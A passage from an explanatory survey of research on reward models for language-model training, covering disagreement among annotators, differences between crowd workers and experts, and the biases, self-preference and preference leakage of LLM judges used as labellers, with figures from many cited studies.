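It is tempting to set 72.4% against the agreement rate of 72.6% and conclude that the reward model was as good as it could be. But agreement between two people is not an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a share q of labellers prefers the more popular answer in a pair. Two labellers drawn at random agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

while a model that always picks the more popular answer is right with probability q. If every pair divides people in the same proportion, an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that q is 0.84, so a perfect model would be right 84% of the time. At the other extreme, labellers might agree unanimously on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 55%. The agreement rate would again be 72.6%, but now no model could do better than 72.6%.

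The true ceiling is between these two figures. InstructGPT's reward model could therefore have been at its limit or more than 11 points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. The higher agreement among the held-out labellers doesn't show that they judged better, because people also agree more when the pairs are easier or when they share a bias.

### What one team's labellers have in common

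All five groups in the cross-validation came from one team of annotators. OpenAI had chosen the team partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, so the screening favoured people with similar preferences. The test can therefore detect individual biases that don't cancel out, but not one that the whole team shares.

Ouyang and colleagues describe a likely case. InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, answering a simple question by suggesting that there was no single answer. The researchers had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that labellers therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. If every group of labellers favoured hedging, overrating it would have raised the reward model's score on the left-out group.

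The separately hired labellers had not gone through the screening, which makes them a somewhat better check, but they came from the same two vendors. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and ask for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

### Reward models don't notice which pairs divide people

People often disagree about which answer to a prompt is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs on which annotators chose different answers, ignoring those on which nobody had more than a slight preference. These contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 before NVIDIA filtered it. They concluded that differences in taste and in how people interpreted the prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. For instance, when one prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server,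 one answer described the server and the other acted as one.

A good reward model should be confident when annotators agree and close to 0.5 when they split. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and recorded the average probability that each model gave to the answer it favoured. These are the results on MultiPref:

| How annotators voted on the test pair | Model trained on majority votes | Model trained on every vote |
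|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| They chose different answers | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Each answer had someone who found it significantly better | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Training on every vote made the model less confident overall, as it should, but the model was still as confident on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

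Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between two reward scores indicates that people disagree. They used AUROC, the probability that the method rates a random pair people disagree on as more divisive than a random pair they agree on, so 0.5 is chance. Their Bradley-Terry models had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.49. Two strong public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.40.

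The Bradley-Terry formula can predict an even split by giving both answers equal scores, so the problem was that the networks had not learned which pairs would cause a split. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each answer and learns from the full spread of votes, including ties and the strength of each preference. It was just as accurate at picking the preferred answer, and its AUROC for detecting disagreement rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Detection is still weak, but the improvement shows that the text contains some information about disagreement that an ordinary reward model doesn't use.

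A developer who used an LLM judge to check the reward model would probably miss the problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed (74%) as in pairs where they agreed (73%).

### Wider populations

The contractors in these datasets are a narrow sample of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers a broader group of 1,500 people born in 75 countries, although the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from 21 language models on a sliding scale.

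The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings. Topics could also explain part of it, because people in different places may ask about different things. But preferences still differed among people who had asked practically the same question, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists.

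*PEBS* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on 1,113 PRISM participants from this more varied pool correctly predicted 64.0% of the preferences of 278 held-out participants. This is lower than InstructGPT's 69.6%, but the prompts and answers differ too much for a useful comparison. PRISM also has only one annotator per prompt, so there is no rate of agreement between annotators from which to estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach.

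Even PRISM may understate how much people differ, because the answers its participants rated are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose among answers selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. Given the same prompts, 21 language models produced English answers that were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the human preferences.

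If none of the answers expresses a traditional view, annotators who would prefer one can't show it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how much this matters by having an LLM judge choose between answers to PRISM prompts based on a single value, such as tradition. They then trained policies on these labels with DPO and other methods that use no separate reward model. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned policies expressed the value better than the starting model little more than half the time. With a deliberately varied set of answers written by one model, the rate was about 70% to 90%. The judge followed the same rule in both cases, so the difference came from the answers.

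This is another reason for caution about InstructGPT's small gap. Most of its comparisons were between answers from OpenAI's own fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, and those answers probably resembled one another. Labellers who differ on religion or politics will look interchangeable if the answers never touch on those differences. The Community Alignment dataset, which the same researchers built from varied answers, would allow a harder test. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, and at least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

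### Whose opinions do the scores match?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) instead measured which people seven already trained open reward models resemble. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the share of people who gave each answer. The comparison gives a value of 1 for a perfect match.

On PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another, and it depended more on the model than on the demographic group. But the models largely agreed on which groups they matched best. On questions from US opinion surveys, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. The best-matched people were from the American South and had less formal education. The rankings were most consistent for income groups (0.91) and barely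 consistent for citizenship (0.05). Elle tried to steer the scores towards particular groups by changing the prompt and found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases.

These results don't show that the models learned their opinions from annotators. Part of the pattern could come from the measure. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores will look like an evenly divided public, so groups whose members disagree with each other may match many models well. The models also started from pretrained language models that already favored some opinions over others. To isolate the annotators' effect, researchers would have to train the same base model on different people's labels for the same answers.

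### Does it help to know who is rating?

If raters have strong individual biases, a model should predict their labels better when it has information about them. This happened in the 2019 tests on people who wrote questions, but the gains have been small for people who only choose between answers.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports the most direct test on reward models. The method learns a set of weights for each user, describing which features of an answer that user likes. The paper compares the accuracy of predictions made with a user's own weights and with another user's. On synthetic data with strong preferences built in, the user's own weights were more accurate by 33 to 40 percentage points. On real labels from PRISM and Community Alignment, the advantage was about zero.

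The method also worked when the researchers planted tastes in PRISM's real answers, so it can detect differences in this kind of text. The real tastes may be too weak to find with so few labels, since the median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a dataset of Reddit summaries with about 3,750 labelled pairs from each of 40 people, which would be a better place to look. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports average gains of 2.0% to 2.8% on users from PRISM and the public voting site Chatbot Arena, but these are gains over earlier personalised reward models, not over a model without any information about the user.

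*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used prompted LLM judges instead of reward models. Thirty-two trained annotators judged conversations from HH-RLHF for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, choosing one answer or calling the pair neutral. The researchers then gave the LLM judge one to eight of an annotator's past judgements and had it predict new ones. As a control, they gave it another annotator's judgements instead.

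| Information given to the LLM judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing would score 33.3%) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Another annotator's judgements | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| The annotator's own judgements | 47.7% | 51.5% |
| Eight of the annotator's own, with spoken reasons (best judge overall) | 58.1% | 55.8% |

This experiment is informative because its control used examples from the wrong person. Predictions scored 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness with examples from the right person than with examples from the wrong one. Both differences were statistically significant, but they cover only the 84% of judgements for which the control was possible. The annotators' recorded explanations of their choices helped most, but ordinary preference datasets rarely include such explanations.

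However, the personalised judge didn't significantly outperform a rule that always predicts each annotator's most frequent label. Much of the difference between these annotators may therefore be how readily they choose "neutral". Among the ten people who judged both kinds of conversation, those who often chose "neutral" on one task tended to choose it often on the other (a correlation of 0.73). This habit reflects how they use the scale, and it would vanish from a dataset that drops ties. On items where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judge predicted the annotator's label correctly 36% to 37% of the time. He and colleagues count this as real individual signal because a majority vote would always be wrong on these items, but random guessing would be right a third of the time.

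Annotators are much easier to identify when they write something. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each decision. A classifier identified the annotator from a single label and explanation 56.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. Accuracy rose to 96.4% when the researchers averaged 50 annotations by the same person.

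Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3, separately on each annotator's labels and explanations. It predicted the annotator's label 63.8% of the time, compared with 47.2% without fine-tuning and 53.5% with 50 of the annotator's examples in the prompt. Some of that gain must come from learning the task, because fine-tuning on anyone's labels would teach the model how these judgements work. They then trained it further with a DPO-style loss, again without a separate reward model, to prefer the target annotator's explanations to those of the other three. The outputs became more recognisable as that person's, but label accuracy slipped to 62.7%, so a model can get better at imitating an annotator's style without getting better at predicting their labels.

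### When a difference is a legitimate preference

Many researchers see the differences between people as legitimate preferences that a model ought to respect, although the discussion so far has treated a failure to predict new people as a fault in the reward model. Shirali and colleagues also start from the view that these preferences are legitimate. They argue that if one policy has to serve everyone, it should follow the average of people's rewards, which developers can't find without information about the annotators. Chen and colleagues likewise treat the other annotators' answers as valid alternatives. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss, where some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one. No single reply is best in this case, so a reward model that predicts only one group's choice isn't wrong about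 quality.

This argument is strongest when the annotator is also the user. PRISM's participants rated answers to their own questions, so their tastes were clearly relevant. InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller might misread what the user intended. A labeller may reasonably prefer long answers, but that is no reason to give them to everyone else. Some disagreements also involve errors in the answers, which annotators can overlook or weigh differently. Zhang and colleagues found that such errors played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

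If annotators disagree mostly because some of them make mistakes, developers should gather more votes per pair and remove annotators who often dissent. But if they disagree mostly because their preferences differ, removing dissenters discards the views of people the model is supposed to serve, and developers should recruit annotators who resemble its users.

Average satisfaction can hide worse outcomes for people whose preferences were left out. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* simulated letting 100 people from the US sample choose a single language model for everybody. When all 100 were white, average satisfaction across the whole sample tended to be higher than when the 100 were representative, but non-white participants were worse off.

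## Do crowd workers and experts teach reward models different things?

Crowd workers and experts often label the same pair of answers differently, and the best-documented reason is that crowd workers overlook factual errors. We don't know how much this changes reward models, because nobody appears to have trained separate models on the two groups' labels for the same answers.

An expert might label a response differently from a crowd worker because the expert noticed an error the crowd worker missed, has different tastes, or received different instructions from the developer. If experts notice more errors, their labels bring a reward model closer to learning the task. If they only have different tastes, the developer has paid to replace one annotator effect with another. If the instructions make the difference, the developer could have given crowd workers the same ones.

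### MultiPref's two pools

The MultiPref dataset was designed for comparing crowd workers with experts. Miranda and colleagues, who released it in 2024, had two crowd workers and two experts judge each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models on a five-point scale. Ferrara and colleagues report that none of the 227 annotators belonged to both groups. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) describes the experts as screened specialists in their fields.

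Miranda and colleagues assumed that annotators within a pool don't vary. Jha shows that they vary a great deal, since the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha gives no such figure for the crowd workers, but both pools were unanimous on 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total), so the two crowd workers agreed on 55% of the pairs on which the two experts agreed. The crowd workers presumably agreed less often on the rest, so they were probably at most slightly more consistent than the experts.

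The crowd workers and the experts gave different labels on 23.6% of those 2,885 pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. Jha found a similar rate of opposite picks, 8.5%, on 246 items from another dataset, MT-Bench. The two groups there were the benchmark's authors and recruited experts, so two qualified groups can contradict each other about as often as experts and crowd workers do.

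Some of this disagreement must be chance. Suppose crowd workers and experts vote in the same way. On a fifth of the pairs, everyone picks a winner at random. On the rest, each person picks the better answer with probability 0.66 and calls a tie with probability 0.34. Both pools would then be internally unanimous on 29% of the pairs. On those pairs, they would name opposite winners 9% of the time and give different labels 36% of the time. The real pools disagreed no more than that. Jha doesn't report a proper baseline, which would regroup the four annotators so that each side had one crowd worker and one expert, and then count the contradictions again.

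Two other results do suggest a real difference between the pools. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, chance alone would typically change each win rate by about one point. Three LLM judges also agreed with the crowd's majority 4 to 7 points more often than with the experts' majority, which would be unlikely if the pools were interchangeable. Neither result shows what the experts did differently.

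Jha conjectured that reward models inherit the disagreement because they learn from individual labels, but did not test this. Since reward models tolerate random errors well, the choice of annotator pool matters for training mainly if the disagreements depend on a feature of the answers, such as length or accuracy.

### Crowd workers miss errors, especially in confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five language models for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using a hidden instruction to make some answers cautious and others assertive. Workers from Prolific, an online recruitment site, marked the errors they found. The researchers then checked a sample of about 60 answers per style themselves to estimate the true error rates.

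| Style of answer | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found fewer errors in assertive answers, whereas the researchers found more. The samples were so small that the researchers' rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two groups is too wide for that to explain. The main obstacle for the workers may have been lack of time. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and the median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two texts. Lack of knowledge probably wasn't the main obstacle, since the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

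A separate group of crowd workers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward assertiveness. But the researchers didn't compare their own overall ratings with the crowd's, so their study shows that the two groups notice different errors, not that they would choose different answers.

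Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, did compare choices. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions, planted errors in some of them and varied the length, checking the results by hand. The crowd consisted of 377 workers from MTurk. The experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and both groups received the same instructions. Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Converted into expected win rates, with a tie counting as half a win, the ratings give:

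| Comparison | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer beats an equally long one with several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer beats a long one with several major errors | 42% | 69% |
| Long correct answer beats a short correct one | 67% | 68% |

This study is the best available for separating the three explanations. Both groups received the same instructions, so instructions can't explain the gap. The results on the planted errors show that experts penalized false statements much more heavily than crowd workers did. The last row shows that both groups preferred longer responses, so hiring experts would not have removed that preference.

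The crowd workers seem to have missed the errors rather than noticed them and not cared. When Wu and Aji asked annotators to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, the crowd gave short answers with several major errors an accuracy rating of 955, against 963 for short correct answers. The gap would probably have been larger if they had seen the errors.

The experts' ratings are rough because they judged only 200 comparisons, and some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of them. The experts weren't specialists, and Wu and Aji chose questions that anyone could understand, leaving out mathematics and coding, so the experts' advantage may have come from taking more care. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowd workers' interface only required them to spend at least 20 seconds. A developer might get some of the same benefit by paying crowd workers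 to take longer.

Experts had their own habits, favouring the answer shown second and declaring ties more readily than the study's LLM judges. Their choices matched the crowd's only slightly more often than chance would predict (0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Instructions change labels too

Hosking and colleagues also found signs that instructions affect labels within a single pool of workers. Workers who had to look for specific errors before giving an overall score gave scores that matched those errors more closely than workers who only rated quality. Some of this may be an artefact, because in the first group the same person marked the errors and gave the score, and someone who dislikes an answer may mark it down for everything. Similarly, when the researchers showed workers answers to the wrong question, the workers marked them as less factual, although being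 off topic doesn't make a statement false.

Experts also respond to instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, relied on specialists earning $250 an hour. It reports that getting them to agree was still a significant challenge, and that asking them to focus on major errors and omissions was a key improvement. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues required the people who verified labels to use a search engine whenever a task involved checking facts, and to have a language model run code before judging whether it was correct. These stricter rules address the weakness that Hosking and colleagues found, and they don't require an expert.

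Only one of these experiments tests whether changing how people label changes the reward a system learns, and it used a delivery game on a grid instead of language. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught some participants to compare stretches of play by regret, which is how far each stretch falls short of the best possible play, and had them practise with feedback before labelling pairs. When the learning algorithm also assumed that people judge by regret, these participants' labels led to near-optimal play more often than a control group's did. This shows that training annotators can change the learned reward, but judging play in a game with a known best strategy is far simpler than judging a chatbot's answers.

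### What specialists' reward models look like

The closest evidence on language comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. They divided the work by subject and set stricter entry requirements for annotators on everything except general prompts. They then trained a separate reward model on each part, starting from the same base model.

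They tested the models on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a version containing a planted error and varies the style of both. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in easy pairs, and the wrong answer is in hard pairs. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Part of the dataset | Requirement for annotators | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | No specialist requirement | 90.4% | 67.5% |
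| Science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) | Degree in a relevant subject | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | Software engineering experience | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The model trained on software engineers' labels was the most easily misled by style. It did worse than the STEM model even at judging code, scoring 65.5% against 68.5% on RM-Bench's code problems and 54.8% against 66.7% on JudgeBench's. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was their own guidelines, which told the engineers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established style, whereas the two benchmarks count only whether it is correct. If so, the model learned what Wang and colleagues had asked for. That isn't clearly a fault, since readable code matters to the people who maintain it.

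The multilingual model differed in the opposite way. Its accuracy on short correct answers fell from 84.7% to 78.3% when the wrong answer became longer, while the accuracy of a model trained on the three English parts together fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. The annotators for the multilingual part came from a different vendor and more often called an answer only slightly better, while the other vendor's annotators tended to give stronger verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The prompts' origin can't fully explain the milder verdicts, because the code prompts came from the same collection and received strong ones.

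None of these gaps can be attributed to the annotators, because each group judged different prompts and answers. Code answers were the longest in the dataset and multilingual answers the shortest, and this difference alone could change what a model learns about length.

The fairest comparison is between the general and STEM models, because their annotators worked for the same vendor under the same standard guidelines and their prompts came from the same collection of chatbot conversations. The two models scored almost the same on easy pairs, and the STEM model scored 2.6 points higher on hard ones despite having about a quarter as much training data. Requiring a degree therefore made little visible difference, although the topics differed and the general annotators, who had also gone through quality control, were probably more careful than the crowd workers in the 2023 studies.

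MultiPref would allow a cleaner test because crowd workers and experts both judged every pair, but so far researchers have combined the two groups' labels. Zhang and colleagues used the combined labels to train reward models, and Ferrara and colleagues used them to train DPO policies, which have no separate reward model. By Ferrara and colleagues' theorem, the existing votes are enough to determine how much more one group favours long answers than the other, but their paper doesn't report that difference.

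## What do reward models take over when a language model does the labelling?

A reward model trained on one language model's labels learns that model's idiosyncratic preferences along with its judgement of quality, and more labels from the same judge don't reduce their influence. The most direct evidence comes from relabelling experiments, in which an LLM judge labels pairs of responses that people had already judged, so that only the annotator changes. The new labels clearly change which responses the reward model scores highly. Yet people who rate the resulting chatbots often like them as much as those trained on the human labels, and sometimes more.

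### One judge, nothing to average out

When one LLM judge labels an entire dataset, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, all its biases are shared across the labels and no other annotators average them out. Suppose annotators' liking for lists varies around the pool's average with a standard deviation of 1.0. If 100 of them label equal shares of a dataset, their individual biases typically shift the learned score for lists by only about 0.1, whereas a single annotator who labelled everything would shift it by their full deviation.

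Developers use LLM labels because they are cheap. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does, so the reward model learns the AI's preferences regardless of what shaped them.

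Sampling several lines of reasoning from the judge for each pair and averaging the verdicts reduces the randomness in its judgements but leaves its systematic preferences in place. When Lee and colleagues tried this, the judge's agreement with people fell.

An LLM label can also reveal more about its annotator than a human vote does. Lee and colleagues recorded the probabilities that their judge, Google's PaLM 2, gave to "1" and "2", so a label might be 0.62 against 0.38. A single label of this kind shows how strongly the judge prefers the list, whereas it takes votes on many similar pairs to show that a person picks the list 62% of the time.

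Some of a judge's habits can be removed before training. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 judge chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of cases, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging the verdicts from both orders cancels this habit. General leniency can cancel too. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compared two judges' quality ratings of the same prompts and reports that Qwen2-72B gave high marks far more readily than Llama-3.3-70B. If a judge is equally lenient towards both answers in a pair, the difference between their ratings stays the same, and so does the preference label. A preference for lists doesn't cancel when only one answer contains a list, because it raises only that answer's rating.

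### What audits find in the judges

Researchers test which biases a judge could pass on by changing one superficial feature of an answer and checking whether its choice changes. The broadest controlled audit is JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers from HelpSteer3-Preference in which people had preferred one answer. For most biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers so that a superficial feature, such as length or a confident tone, favoured the one people had rejected. They then counted how many of each judge's correct choices became wrong. They tested 11 LLM judges and seven reward models, of which the table shows four and two.

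| Model | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Specific-sounding detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2) | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

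Length misled o4-mini more than twice as often as formatting did, while the reverse was true for Claude. Replacing one judge with the other would therefore expose the reward model to a different bias, even though both were about 84% accurate on the original pairs.

These percentages overstate the bias of the better judges, because an inconsistent judge will also change some answers by chance. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude lost 384 correct judgements after the changes but gained 291, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, a fall of 22 points. Zhou and colleagues also kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human choice. This removes pairs whose quality had changed, but it also removes any pair that Gemini misjudged, so the benchmark will tend to miss biases that other judges share with Gemini.

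Formatting changes flipped the preferences of Skywork's newer reward model less than half as often as those of the older one. Labelling for the older data mixture had relied mostly on the reward model ArmoRM. For the newer collection, Liu and colleagues used at least nine language models from several companies, gave them nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, and showed them up to eight labelled examples per pair. Using many judges should cancel some individual biases, but the newer collection is also hundreds of times larger, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labelling alone.

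Rewritten answers are somewhat artificial. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) instead studied real answers to scientific questions, and all the answers cited sources. Researchers had already judged 12,249 pairs of answers, and Hou and colleagues had four LLM judges label the same pairs in both orders. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression similar to the Bradley-Terry model that also accounts for which systems wrote the answers and for the question's type and subject. It estimates how much each feature of an answer changes its chance of winning when the other features stay the same.

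People slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points when people judged and by 5.2 to 7.5 points when LLMs did. All four LLM judges also rewarded content missing from the other answer much more strongly than people did. Pooling the four judges' labels would leave both exaggerated preferences in place.

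The judges differed on other features. The same increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chances by 3.5 points with people and by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, but had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while people and Skywork-Critic showed no clear preference about length. The human annotators could open the cited sources and the LLM judges couldn't, which may explain some of the differences over citations but doesn't explain why the LLM judges differed on length.

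Telling a judge to ignore length doesn't seem to help much. A widely used judging prompt, reproduced in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes such an instruction. When Hou and colleagues added a similar one to their own prompt, each judge made the same choice as before on at least 97% of the pairs.

Both audits test for biases that researchers already suspected. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. A larger model rewrites wrong answers to make them more tempting, analyses the judge's explanations when it accepts them, and proposes possible biases. Lai and colleagues then add each proposed feature to wrong answers in JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, and keep the proposal if the judge makes more errors. They found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small open models, including preferences for novelty and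 for answers that repeat the source text exactly. On average, these features raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points.

The counts are probably too high because they include any increase in errors, however small. Still, the largest increase was 11.1 points in maths, where taste should matter least. Methods such as BA-DPO would probably miss a bias towards novelty, because they remove only the biases that a developer declares, and few developers would think to declare that one.

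### Can choices alone reveal the chooser?

If a judge's tastes are distinctive, its choices alone should identify it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They showed ten language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events, characters and settings. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did so 30 times. For each selection, the researchers found the five most similar ones and guessed from those which model had made it. They were right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

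Geva and colleagues identified annotators from their writing, and this experiment shows that choices can be enough. But picking 20 items from 200 can convey about 90 bits of information, while a preference label conveys at most one, so a single label could hardly identify a judge. Tens of thousands of preference labels might, although nobody seems to have tried it. A reward model doesn't need to identify its judge. It only needs to learn the same regularities in the choices, which training collects across the whole dataset.

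Researchers have often reported that language-model judges favour their own answers, a tendency called self-preference. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded some of its own answers. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings that language models gave their own answers with the ratings they received from other models. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, GLM-4-Flash overrated itself by 90%, whereas GPT-4o underrated itself by 38%. Developers therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting the same amount for every judge.

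These figures depend on the other judges being right on average. A model may also rate its own answers highly because they are good. Chae and colleagues tried to separate self-preference from quality by having the ten models score all the story selections on a seven-point scale, without telling them which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly all the other judges rated them highly too. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a margin of error of about 0.05.

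The bias returned when selections were labelled as the judge's own or another model's. Judges scored selections labelled as their own about 0.4 points higher, whether or not the label was true. Preference datasets can avoid this by hiding who wrote each answer. Hiding the author can't remove a judge's preference for its own writing style, though, and the experiment couldn't detect that preference because the selections contained no writing by the models.

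A smaller comparison does suggest some favouritism in ordinary text. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a toolkit that uses a language model as annotator to measure traits such as politeness in chatbots' answers. Replacing a Gemini annotator with a Claude one lowered the measured strength of the traits in Gemini models by 0.025 and raised it in Claude models by 0.016, relative to the change for GPT models. Because these figures are relative, a difference in the annotators' general severity can't explain them. Both changes are in the direction expected from favouritism, but they are small, and the comparison covers only labels, not a reward model trained on them.

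### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where one language model writes the training data for a student model and a related language model later judges the student. They found that the judge overrates the student, and they call this preference leakage. The study looked at judges that evaluate finished chatbots and trained no separate reward models, but it shows how much of a judge's preference can pass into another model through training data.

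Li, Sun and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the data's author and the judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either because developers fine-tuned it from the other or because they trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure leakage, the researchers trained two students from the same pretrained model, one on answers by GPT-4o and the other on answers by Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two students' answers. The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate across both judges. If each student wins 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, its average is 50%. The 12-point difference between 62% and 50% is 24% of that average, so the score is 24%.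 A score of zero means the choice of judge makes no difference.

These are the scores for students based on Mistral 7B, averaged over two benchmarks:

| How the judge was connected to the student | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
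| A model from an older or newer series in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between answers, and the student learned from its choices through DPO | 5.2% |
| The student saw a few of the judge's answers in its prompt, without training | −2.7% |

The score also depends on which teachers are compared. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, perhaps because their preferences are similar.

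The DPO result is the most relevant to preference labels. The researchers first fine-tuned the student on answers written by people, then sampled two of its own answers to each prompt and had GPT-4o or Gemini pick the better one. The judge supplied no text, yet the student's win rate still depended on which judge made the choices. The score of 5.2% corresponds to winning about 53% of the time under its own judge and 47% under the other. The effect is much smaller than when the judge writes the answers, and chance could account for some of it, since the score was 7.7% on one benchmark and only 2.7% on the other. DPO uses no separate reward model, so the result shows what a policy can learn from a judge's choices through DPO's implicit reward.

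When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, so they weren't favouring students they recognised. But the answers did contain traces of the teacher, because a small BERT classifier could use them to identify which of three teachers a student had learned from, with 82.4% accuracy. Style and formatting seem to be important traces. In a later test with GPT and Gemini as teachers, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. A judge can thus reward its own habits in a student's answers without being able to identify their source.

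### When an LLM judge relabels human comparisons

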